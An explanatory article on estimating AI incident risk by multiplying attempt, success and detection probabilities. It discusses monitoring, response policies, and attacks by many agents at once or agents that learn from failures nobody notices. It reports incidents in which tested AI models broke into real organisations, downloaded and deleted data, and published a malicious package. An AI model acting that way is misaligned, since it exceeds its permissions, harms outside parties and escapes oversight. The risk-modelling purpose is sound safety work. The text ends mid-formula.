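# Decomposing AI incident risk into attempt, success and detection probabilities

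## Risk as a chain of stages: the background

Decomposition into attempt, success and detection is a way of estimating how likely a harmful incident is. The incident happens only if a person or AI system attempts it, the attempt is one that would work if nobody intervened, and nobody stops it in time. An analyst estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, then multiplies the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have estimated accident risk in much this way since the 1970s, and security specialists use similar methods for physical and digital break-ins. Researchers now apply the method to advanced AI, both to misuse by people and to misaligned action, meaning harmful action that an AI system takes on its own against the intentions of those who run it.

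Suppose an insurance company keeps confidential customer records and gives its staff an AI agent, a program that runs on a language model and can search files, run code and send messages with little supervision. The agent might copy the records out of the company without permission, either on its own or because someone used it to do so, such as a disgruntled employee or an outsider with a stolen login. How likely is this within a year?

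An *incident* is a harmful outcome in a specified place and period, such as an AI agent leaking this company's records between January and December. "The risk that AI leaks data" has no probability until someone specifies whose data and by when. Even then, the probability is hard to estimate directly. If the company has used the agent for three years without a leak, a yearly risk of one in ten fits that record (the chance of three years without a leak would be about 73%), and so does one in ten thousand. The separate stages of attempt, success and detection leave more evidence than the whole incident does. Logs may contain failed attempts, testers can run the agent on a dummy database to see how far it gets, and the security team can stage attempts and count how many it catches.

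### Conditional probability and the chain rule

P(B | A), or "the probability of B given A", is the probability of B among only those cases in which A happens:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiply both sides by P(A), and the probability that both happen comes out as P(A) × P(B | A). A third event joins in the same way, with its probability taken among the cases in which the first two have happened. This is the chain rule. For the stolen records it gives:

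P(incident) = P(attempt) × P(unhindered success | attempt) × P(no timely detection | attempt and unhindered success)

An *attempt* is an action by a person or an AI system directed at the harmful outcome, so a clerk who mails the wrong spreadsheet by mistake has not made one. *Unhindered success* means that the attempt would get the records out if nobody intervened, so it can be true of an attempt that the security team stops halfway. *Timely detection* means that somebody notices the attempt early enough to stop it, and does stop it. An alarm that goes off after the records have gone is *late detection*, which helps with the clean-up but counts as a miss in the product above.

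These invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose there are 1,000 companies just like this one, each with at most one attempt in the year. Somebody or something makes an attempt at 100 of them. At 50 of those 100, the attempt would succeed if nobody intervened, and at 10 of those 50, nobody stops it in time. The chance of an incident at any one company is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%, which matches the ten incidents per 1,000 companies.

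The rule holds exactly for any three events, whether or not they are independent, but each probability must be conditional on the earlier stages, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Suppose the security team correctly reports that it stops 90% of attempts. That figure covers all 100 attempts, including the 50 hopeless ones, which the team caught every time. It caught 40 of the 50 competent attempts, or 80%, so the third factor should be 0.2. An analyst who uses the overall miss rate of 10% instead gets 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is half the true risk of 0.01, even though each figure is accurate.

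### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree shows the same calculation as a diagram. It starts from an initial event, or from normal conditions, and branches at each stage into the possible outcomes.

```
1,000 companies, one year
├─ nobody tries: 900 ........................ no incident
└─ attempt: 100
   ├─ would fail even if left alone: 50 ..... no incident
   └─ would succeed if left alone: 50
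      ├─ somebody stops it in time: 40 ...... no incident
      └─ nobody stops it in time: 10 ........ INCIDENT
```

Each branch in an event tree has a probability conditional on reaching its fork. The probabilities at each fork sum to one, and multiplying them along a path gives the probability of that path's outcome. The tree also includes harmless outcomes, and some of these are more worrying than others. Forty attempts that would have caused a loss if the security team hadn't stopped them are worse news than fifty that could never have worked.

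A fault tree works backward from an outcome. The analyst asks what would have to be true for the outcome to happen, then asks the same of each answer. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough.

```
INCIDENT: records leave the company within the year
└─ AND
   ├─ attempt
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ the agent tries on its own
   │     └─ a person tries, using the agent
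   ├─ the attempt would succeed if left alone
   └─ nobody stops it in time
      └─ OR
         ├─ monitoring never sees the activity
         ├─ monitoring sees it but raises no flag
         └─ the flag goes up, but the response comes too late
```

An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs. The textbook version treats the inputs as independent, so an analyst must enter conditional probabilities to get the same answer as the chain rule. An OR gate adds the probabilities of its inputs and subtracts the overlap: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Each company has at most one attempt, so the overlap at the upper OR gate is zero, and the 100 attempts are the sum of 40 by agents and 60 by people. The lower OR gate splits the misses, which were a single branch of the event tree, into types that need different fixes. For example, of the ten misses, monitoring might have failed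 to capture five, captured four without flagging them, and flagged one too late.

This compact drawing applies one success rate to both *pathways* (a pathway is one specified sequence of events from an attempt to the harmful outcome), which hides any difference between them. Suppose that 10 of the 40 attempts by agents would work, and 40 of the 60 by people. The average success rate is one half, as before. If the agents then try twice as often, applying the average gives 70 attempts that would work, but the correct number is 60 (20 by agents and 40 by people). When pathways differ this much, it is safer to draw a tree for each and add the results.

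Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in 1962 for the launch system of the Minuteman missile, but the nuclear industry had wanted a similar method for longer. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history for the US nuclear regulator, describes a 1953 memorandum in which the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works proposed treating a reactor disaster as a "chain of events", examining each event, and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers knew little about each other's fields. In the 1960s a contractor tried again and estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The lowest estimate implies that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe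 before a major accident. Officials came to blame these unrealistically low estimates on accidents in which one shared cause makes several parts fail.

The landmark study is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale application of event trees and fault trees. The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, could not estimate the risk of a core melt by counting past cases, because there had been none in some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation. Instead, the team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system along a path would fail. The fault trees used data on pumps, pipes and valves and on errors by operators and maintenance crews. Combining the paths, the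 team estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and about one accident that would soon kill ten or more people per 3,000,000 reactor-years. Since a large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel, dividing the second rate by the first gives the conditional probability that a core melt would be that deadly, roughly 1 in 150.

The study's reputation fell faster than that of its method. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the fault trees but found, as Bartel recounts, that the team had considerably underestimated its uncertainties and that the executive summary oversold the results. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that Rasmussen's team had been the first to identify as more important than people thought.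 The accident showed the value of the study's analysis of accident paths, even though its error bars had been too narrow.

### The same idea in security

A pump has no intentions, and the reactor study needed no term for an attempt. In security somebody is trying.

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), all at Lockheed Martin, described computer intrusions as a "kill chain", a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Their chain has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives", which usually means taking data out. The intruder must complete every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion, and they concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage. The chain doesn't include probabilities,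 but if an intruder has a 90% chance of completing each phase, given the phases before, the chance of completing all seven is only 48%. That figure is for one attempt, and Hutchins and colleagues stress that serious intruders try repeatedly. An agent that already has access to the insurer's database starts near the end of the chain, so it has few phases left to complete.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for quantifying cyber risk, usually in money. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard for the method, divides risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency of losses is the frequency of "threat events", in which somebody acts against the asset, multiplied by "vulnerability", the conditional probability that such an act leads to a loss. The frequency of threat events depends in turn on how often a potential attacker comes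 into contact with the asset and how likely the attacker then is to act. For the insurer, contact might mean 2,000 agent sessions a year, each of them an *opportunity*, or occasion on which an attempt could be made. If one session in 20,000 leads to an attempt, there are on average 0.1 attempts a year. Vulnerability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the company expects one loss in a hundred years. At $3 million a loss, the average cost is $30,000 a year. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) uses the same split but calls vulnerability "susceptibility".

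FAIR fits one of the insurer's two pathways better than the other. The Open Group's standard mentions artificially intelligent attackers, but its example is malicious programs, which it treats as extensions of the people who wrote them. That covers a person who uses the agent as a tool, but not an agent that copies the records out without being told to. Jackson and colleagues raise the same objection to cybersecurity frameworks generally, arguing that their designers had human-driven threats in mind and made no room for AI systems as attackers in their own right.

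Guards and fences have an equation of their own. Caskey, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Foundations for Protecting Materials and Facilities from those with Malicious Intent*, give its standard form, as people use it at Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US Department of Energy:

Risk = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

P_A is the probability of an attack within a specified period, P_E the probability that the protection system is effective against it, and C the consequence if the attacker achieves the goal. An earlier Sandia paper, Jaeger's *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, used the same three terms. Protection engineers often split P_E further, into the probability that guards interrupt the intruder and the probability that they then prevail. Timely detection can be split the same way, into noticing the attempt soon enough and stopping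 it. Caskey and colleagues warn that a calculated risk reflects one moment and one set of perspectives, while attackers and defences both keep changing. This warning applies to every method described here.

For the insurer, 1 − P_E is 0.1, the same as FAIR's vulnerability. Both numbers combine whether the attempt would work with whether anyone would stop it. With AI agents there is good reason to keep these separate. Different tests measure them, one of what the agent can do and one of what the monitors catch. They can also change independently, since a new model may double the probability that an attempt would work while the monitoring stays the same.

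### Safety cases and the demand for estimates

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The insurer's safety case might start from the claim that the chance of losing records through the agent is below 2% a year, then give evidence for each of the three factors and reasons to think that the list of pathways is complete. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safety cases from risk models. It defines risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. A safety case aims to do neither, but the paper recommends using risk models as a source of evidence for it. The paper also finds that most published attempts to estimate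 AI risk go no further than measuring what a model can do. For the insurer, a test in which the agent gets the records out half the time would provide an estimate of the second factor but not the other two.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend that developers of the most advanced systems assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society. Developers who sign the Code of Practice under the EU Act are to carry out both risk estimation and risk modelling. Part of the motive is that verbal descriptions of risk from different companies are hard to compare, whereas a regulator could check an estimated probability and severity against a limit fixed in advance, as Touzet and colleagues propose. Signatories are to use "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define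 them, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

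## How the three probabilities combine over one attempt and over many

Each of the 1,000 companies in the example had at most one attempt in the year. A real agent that fails may try again, and by then somebody may have noticed the first attempt. Before accounting for repeated attempts, though, the three factors need compatible units. Otherwise, their product can be meaningless even if each figure is correct.

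### Outcome, period and unit

The probability that an AI system causes harm depends on which event is measured. The chance that one given interaction causes harm is usually low, while the chance that at least one interaction during the year does so is much higher. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) illustrate the importance of this choice with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which can mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for 40% of the day, in which case rain by evening is nearly certain. They worry that companies will pick whichever reading suits them, which they call "risk hacking".

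The insurer could do this using only correct figures. The earlier figures give a risk per session of 1/20,000 × 0.5 × 0.2, or five in a million. Over 2,000 sessions a year, the risk is about 1%, and this annual figure is the one to compare with a limit of 2% a year.

Only the attempt factor should carry a unit of time or exposure, such as attempts per session or per year. The success and detection factors are proportions. Suppose a vendor reports that its monitor flags 5% of suspicious actions, and an attempt takes 40 such actions. An analyst who enters 0.95 as the chance of getting past the monitor has used the chance for one action instead of the chance for a whole attempt. If the flags are independent, the chance that all 40 actions pass is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13.

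Published models allow the same mistake. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly volume of attacks, which they describe as the number of "attack attempts, or opportunities", by the chance of success and the harm per success. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of causing a leak, entering the insurer's 2,000 yearly opportunities instead of its 0.1 yearly attempts raises the estimate from one leak a century to 200 a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes this mistake less likely by separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes in a year.

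Models that start from a frequency, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also does, produce an expected number of incidents, or an expected harm if they include severity. The expected number is close to the probability of at least one incident only when it is small. With 20 attempts a year, the insurer should expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 leaks, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. If attempts arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%.

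Detection also needs a time limit. Suppose the security team finds 95% of leaks within the year, but mostly in audits after the records have gone. Using the remaining 5% as the third factor gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a quarter of the true risk, because the team found most of the leaks too late to prevent them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six test runs, that were all detected late. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on simulated break-ins, and a misconfiguration had left some of the test machines connected to the internet. In each incident, a model got into an outside organisation's real systems, at first taking them for part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting a review on 23 July, and the two organisations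 it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

In the three-factor product, each of these counts as a miss. The discovery still affected what could happen next, since Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. Late detection can prevent a second incident, and a *failed* attempt found a week later can end a series before any attempt succeeds.

### The naive formula and the response policy

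If each of n attempts has the same independent probability p of causing the incident, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 this gives 9.6% for five attempts and 64% for fifty, and it approaches certainty as the attempts go on.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents this formula but rejects it. Its n counts "subsystems", such as one AI agent together with the software that monitors it. The paper's objection, which it credits to Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, is that operators see failed attempts and react to them. If the insurer's staff catch the agent sending customer files to an outside address on its second attempt, the agent will probably never make a fiftieth.

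Statisticians know this mistake from the study of competing risks, where one event, such as a patient's death from another cause, rules out the event of interest. *Competing Risks* (2025) shows that ignoring the competing event leaves people in the calculation who should have been removed, and that the resulting overestimate grows with the probability of the competing event. For the insurer, the competing event is capture, and the naive formula still counts attempts by an agent that is no longer running.

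Clymer and colleagues call the operator's reaction to a failed attempt its *response policy*. They work with a deliberately extreme one: after a single clear and competent attempt, the developer withdraws all its AI systems until its safety case has passed review again. Under this "one and done" policy, a catastrophe happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. That gives a split into two parts, and it is the origin, in 2024, of this way of estimating the risk from AI systems that act on their own:

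P(incident) = P(at least one competent attempt) × P(one succeeds before any is caught | at least one competent attempt)

The second part replaces both the success factor and the detection factor, and it covers a whole series of attempts.

"Competent" must mean the same thing in both parts. Clymer and colleagues leave the definition to the developer, and suggest that for biological weapons a request to a protein sequencing lab might qualify. The insurer might count any time the agent opens the customer table and tries to send part of it out. A stricter definition would lower the first probability and raise the second, which is fine if both parts use it. But an analyst who counts every odd file search in the first part and tests only well-planned thefts for the second will get a product that is too high.

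### Success before capture

Take a better-protected database than before, with new invented numbers. Of 100 competent attempts, 10 would get the records out if nobody intervened. The security team stops 8 of these and 2 succeed. The other 90 would fail anyway, perhaps because the agent lacks a permission it needs. The team notices 22 of those and misses 68. Each attempt therefore has three possible results:

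- it succeeds, with probability s = 0.02
- the team catches it, with probability c = 0.30
- neither, with probability r = 0.68

The 0.30 includes catches of attempts that could never have worked. Those catches had to stay out of the third factor in the single-attempt product, but they belong in the sum here because, under "one and done", catching any attempt ends the series, whether or not it could have worked.

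For the agent to succeed on its third attempt, the first two must end in neither success nor capture, which has a probability of 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.02. If the probabilities stay the same from one attempt to the next, the chance of success on attempt k is rᵏ⁻¹s, and the chance of success at any point is the sum

T = s + rs + r²s + r³s + …

This is a geometric series, in which each term is r times the one before. Everything after the first term is r times the whole sum, so T = s + rT, which rearranges to T = s / (1 − r). Since the three probabilities add up to one, 1 − r is s + c, and the result is the formula that Clymer and colleagues give:

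P(success before capture) = P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

With the numbers above, this probability is 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.0625. The calculation leaves out the 68% of attempts that settle nothing. Craps works the same way: a player who has thrown a 4 keeps throwing until either another 4 (a win) or a 7 (a loss) comes up. Three of the 36 combinations of two dice make 4 and six make 7, so the chance of winning is 3/9, however many other throws come in between.

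If the agent can make at most n attempts, the sum loses everything after its nth term. That missing tail is rⁿ times the whole, which leaves

P(success before capture, at most n attempts) = [s / (s + c)] × (1 − rⁿ)

| Attempt | Chance that the series gets this far | Chance of success on this attempt | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.0136 | 0.0336 |
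| 3 | 0.462 | 0.0092 | 0.0428 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.0063 | 0.0491 |
| 5 | 0.214 | 0.0043 | 0.0534 |
| No limit | | | 0.0625 |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent makes any competent attempt during the year. The yearly risk is 0.2% if it tries only once, about 0.53% if it makes up to five attempts, and 0.625% if it continues until it succeeds or is caught. The naive formula gives 0.96% for five attempts and 10% without a limit. The 10% is multiplied in only once because it is the chance that the agent starts a series of attempts at all.

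The chance of success over an unlimited series of attempts depends only on the ratio of s to c, so it can mislead about a short series. If s and c both fall to a tenth of their values, that chance is still 6.25%, but the chance of success within five attempts drops from 5.3% to 0.9%. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) makes this point in a more general model and recommends reporting such ratios together with the number of attempts or the speed at which runs end.

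In Bouke's model a run can also end because the agent finishes its task or stops and asks for help, and each of these endings adds to the denominator. Suppose that on each try at an ordinary task the agent has a 0.002 chance of leaking records, a 0.05 chance of being stopped by a monitor and a 0.5 chance of finishing. Without a limit on tries, the chance that the run ends in a leak is 0.002 / 0.552, or 0.36%. If the task is impossible, the agent can never finish, and the chance rises to 0.002 / 0.052, or 3.8%, even though the agent behaves the same way on each try. Because these are tries at the assigned task, most of them innocent, the 0.002 already includes the chance that the agent oversteps, and multiplying by a separate attempt probability would count that chance twice.

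Bouke also solves the capped formula for the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk within a given tolerance. If the insurer will accept a 5% chance of success before capture, the cap can be four attempts, according to the table. If it will accept 6.25%, it needs no cap. The result holds only if the cap does not change the probabilities, and an agent that knows it has one attempt left may behave differently.

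### Failures that teach the attacker

The derivation treats the fifth attempt as a repeat of the first. Clymer and colleagues concede that this is wrong: an AI system that fails without getting caught may have learned something about the controls. The series then needs a separate probability for each attempt:

s₁ + r₁s₂ + r₁r₂s₃ + …

Suppose the agent's chance of success rises by two percentage points after each unnoticed failure, from 0.02 on the first attempt to 0.10 on the fifth, while the chance of capture stays at 0.30. The chance of success over five attempts is then 11.5%, more than twice the 5.3% in the table. If the chance of any competent attempt in a year is 10%, the yearly risk is about 1.15%.

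Their remedy is to let the AI system fail a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success rate. If four practice attempts brought the rate to 0.10, and the tester then treated that rate as fixed, the formula would give 0.10 / 0.40 = 25% with no limit on attempts and 23% for five attempts. That is twice the figure for gradual learning, so the method overestimates the risk, at least if the deployed agent gets no more practice than the tested one.

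People learn too, and may spend weeks on one project. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates users whose probability of success grows as they work, at a rate that depends on how far along they are and which AI assistant they use. If the safeguards fail when a simulated user is halfway through, the user continues from there. Treating each day's work as a new and identical trial would miss this progress.

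### Attempts at the same time

Catching one attempt can prevent others only if the others come later. Clymer and colleagues call it a "blitzkrieg" when many AI systems attack at once, before the developer can respond. Catching one system then doesn't stop the others, so the naive formula is correct again. Four simultaneous, independent attempts, each with a 0.02 chance of success, have a 7.8% chance of producing at least one leak. That is already more than the 6.25% maximum for an endless series of attempts made one after another. With fifty simultaneous attempts, the chance is 64%.

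A planned attack of this kind would require the AI systems to agree on when to begin, so Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring their communications. Anthropic found no coordination in the incidents it investigated, each of which involved a single instance of Claude. But slow detection can have much the same effect without a plan. Four of the six test runs reached the same organisation, and Anthropic learned of them only in its July review. For this calculation, attempts count as simultaneous if they all happen before the operator notices and reacts, whether that takes a minute or three months.

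How many agents a detection stops matters as much as how quickly it stops them. Suppose five agents each make up to five attempts, and catching one agent stops only that agent. Each agent has a 5.34% chance of succeeding at least once, so by Bouke's formula for several agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0534)⁵, or about 24%. If catching any agent stopped them all, and the attempts came one at a time, the 25 attempts would form a single series and the chance would be 6.25%.

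The 24% figure holds if the five agents succeed or fail independently, an assumption that Bouke says needs its own justification. Agents built on the same model and working in the same environment may well succeed or fail together, for instance because the monitoring has the same blind spot for all of them. However strongly their outcomes are linked, the chance that at least one succeeds lies between 5.3%, the figure for one agent, and 26.7%, five times as much.

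### Responses short of a shutdown

Clymer and colleagues chose "one and done" for clarity, and expect real developers to take milder steps, such as withdrawing some of their systems or spending more on monitoring. Two companies described their policies in August 2026, after AI models under test broke into outside organisations.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring detecting concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and restarted research piece by piece. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the response to an agent that tries to escape a test environment is to block the action,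 end that one task and alert a human. Anthropic also paused some evaluations and training, and had resumed most of the training by the end of the month. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

Whether a pause after an hour comes soon enough depends on how long the attempt takes. If copying the insurer's customer table takes ten minutes, the pause comes too late to stop that attempt, though it may still prevent the next one.

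A weaker policy can enter the formula as a probability q that a catch really ends the series. The chance of capture c becomes qc, and the limit becomes s / (s + qc). With s = 0.02 and c = 0.30 as before, and all other probabilities unchanged:

| What a catch does | One attempt | Up to 5 | Up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ends the series (q = 1) | 2% | 5.3% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Ends it half the time (q = 0.5) | 2% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
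| Never ends it (q = 0) | 2% | 9.6% | 64% | 100% |

The difference between the best response and none is less than a factor of two over five attempts, but a factor of ten over fifty. An operator who expects at most a handful of attempts would therefore gain more from making each one less likely to succeed. For an agent that runs thousands of sessions, the response policy may matter more than anything else in the calculation.

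Repairs can reduce the risk, though by less than a shutdown. Suppose the insurer never switches the agent off but fixes a weakness after each catch, which halves the agent's chance of success from then on. If the chance of capture stays at 0.30, the total chance of success over an unlimited series is about 12%. This is twice the figure for a full shutdown, but if the operator does nothing, success is eventually certain. The 12% figure assumes that every repair works as well as the first. Ending only the task in which the catch occurred, with no repair and no further action by the human who gets the alert, reduces the risk much less because later tasks start new series, as with the five agents.

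An analyst needs evidence for the chosen value of q, and a promise is poor evidence. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from databases of publicly reported AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They caution that a reported response may be only an announced commitment, and that a report does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked. If the insurer's safety case relies on switching the agent off after one catch, a record of drills in which staff did so would support the claim better than the written policy.

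When attackers are human, the usual response is to remove the person and leave the AI system running. Clymer and colleagues mention locking users out for longer after each failed attempt to get round an AI system's safeguards, as phones do after a wrong PIN. Even permanently banning someone the first time they are caught stops only that person. If 20 outsiders with stolen logins each keep trying until they succeed or are banned, and each has a 6.25% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one gets the records is 72%.

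A ban also changes how many attempts each person makes, which models of misuse often treat as fixed. With these probabilities, an attacker who stops only at success or capture makes an average of 1 / 0.32, or about three, attempts. An analyst who assumes ten attempts per attacker per year, each with a 0.02 chance of success, will expect 0.2 successful thefts per attacker. If the insurer enforces the ban, the true figure is about 0.06.

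## Attempt: how often people or AI systems try

So far the attempt rate has been an assumption. The insurer expects 0.1 attempts a year, split in the first example into 0.06 by people using the agent and 0.04 by the agent on its own. To defend these numbers, an analyst needs a count of people for the first and a rate of behaviour per run for the second.

### Counting people

For misuse, the expected number of attempts is

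attempts per year = people with both intent and access × attempts per person per year

Suppose 300 people can use the insurer's agent, and in any year one in 5,000 such people wants to steal the records. The expected number of would-be thieves is then 0.06 a year, which gives 0.06 expected attempts if each tries once. If each tries five times, the expected number of attempts rises to 0.3, but the chance that anyone tries stays at about 6%. The formula for success before capture uses the 6% because it starts from the chance of any attempt.

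Access to AI can raise both the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. Someone who could never write a database query can now ask an AI for one, and an attempt that used to take a weekend may now take minutes. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated this *uplift* (the increase in risk due to access to an AI system, compared with the same actors without it) for one type of attack. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Their estimates varied far more for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage than for the probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while one expert's estimate of the number of attackers can easily be 100 times another's.

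The researchers also had language models simulate experts. The simulated experts came close to the human ones on probabilities but disagreed with them more on quantities, often predicting much less uplift. The simulations are therefore least reliable where human experts disagree most. If one analyst expects 0.06 would-be thieves and another expects 0.6, their final risk estimates differ by a factor of ten, even if the insurer has measured the other two stages carefully.

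### Propensity and opportunity

For an agent acting on its own, the expected number of attempts is the number of opportunities times its *propensity*, the probability that it makes an attempt when it has an opportunity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as tendencies to exhibit particular behaviours and distinguishes them from capabilities, the main subject of AI evaluation so far. An agent that could copy out the customer table every time it tried might try only once in a thousand runs, or never.

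*PropensityBench* (2025) describes one way to test whether an AI agent will try something forbidden. The agent gets a task and two tools, one safe and one that the scenario's rules clearly forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent must either keep trying it or use the forbidden one, which works. The testers also send messages that add pressure, to see whether the agent's choice changes. Since using the forbidden tool takes no special skill, the result depends little on the agent's capabilities.

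A rate from such a test applies only to sessions where the permitted route is blocked. Suppose the insurer's agent breaks the rule in one out of 1,000 blocked sessions, and 40 of its 2,000 yearly sessions are blocked. The expected number of attempts is 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 a year. Applying the rate to all 2,000 sessions would give 2 attempts a year, which is 50 times too high.

### When breaking a rule counts as an attempt

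Suppose the insurer's agent has to back up the customer table, finds the company's server full and sends the table to a free storage site instead. The agent has broken a rule and moved the records outside the company, but it did not intend to harm anyone. Does this count as an attempt?

Published definitions differ. Anthropic's case studies of what it calls agentic misalignment describe a model that "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions", which would exclude the backup. A pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025) covers "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes, and excludes lesser misalignment such as flattering users. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects, so the backup would count regardless of the agent's reasons.

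The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are a good case for trying out these definitions. In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment of them, which added a fourth incident and a seventh test run. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. A real company had a similar name, and the model could reach it over the internet. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. It attributed them partly to "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

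Defining an attempt by the action's purpose works better for estimating risk. If the agent acted in order to get the records out, it made an attempt, even if getting them out was only a means to finishing its task. All four runs count by this test, as does the backup. A definition based on motive would count none of the four runs, even though a company lost control of its user data, which is what the insurer fears. A definition based on effects would include them, but it would also include the clerk who mails the wrong spreadsheet. An insurer that also worries about clerks' mistakes needs a separate pathway for accidents.

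Excluding cases where the model thought it had permission would make the count of attempts depend on what the model believed, which is hard to establish. Another of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It then used a login leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed the package to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because of such statements. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that its own earlier claims about what Claude believed were too strong. A count based on belief could therefore have changed between July and September, even though the transcripts had not.

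The reason for an attempt still helps to predict the next one. Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points partway through the incident, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead significantly less often. Giving Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. An insurer might therefore prevent some attempts with clearer instructions. Those instructions may not stop an agent with its own aims, which might also wait for a better opportunity. It makes sense to count both kinds of behaviour as attempts but estimate their probabilities separately.

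Even with a settled definition, the rate depends on what counts as an opportunity. Anthropic's first scan found six harmful runs in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to cybersecurity, found only the seven known runs at that level of severity, or one in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated Mythos 5's situation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The insurer should use the rate from the situations most like its own sessions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

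The unit used for an attempt rate also matters. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single responses by the model), or two per million. If each of the insurer's sessions takes 200 completions, there could still be up to 0.8 transfers a year.

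Lists of incidents don't supply rates, because they have no denominator. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, which evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR also found more than 100 cases of models cheating on tasks, and thinks there were probably more attempts that failed.

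### What zero attempts shows

Suppose testers run the agent 10,000 times on a dummy database and it never tries to take the records. If the true attempt rate is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to reject any rate that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

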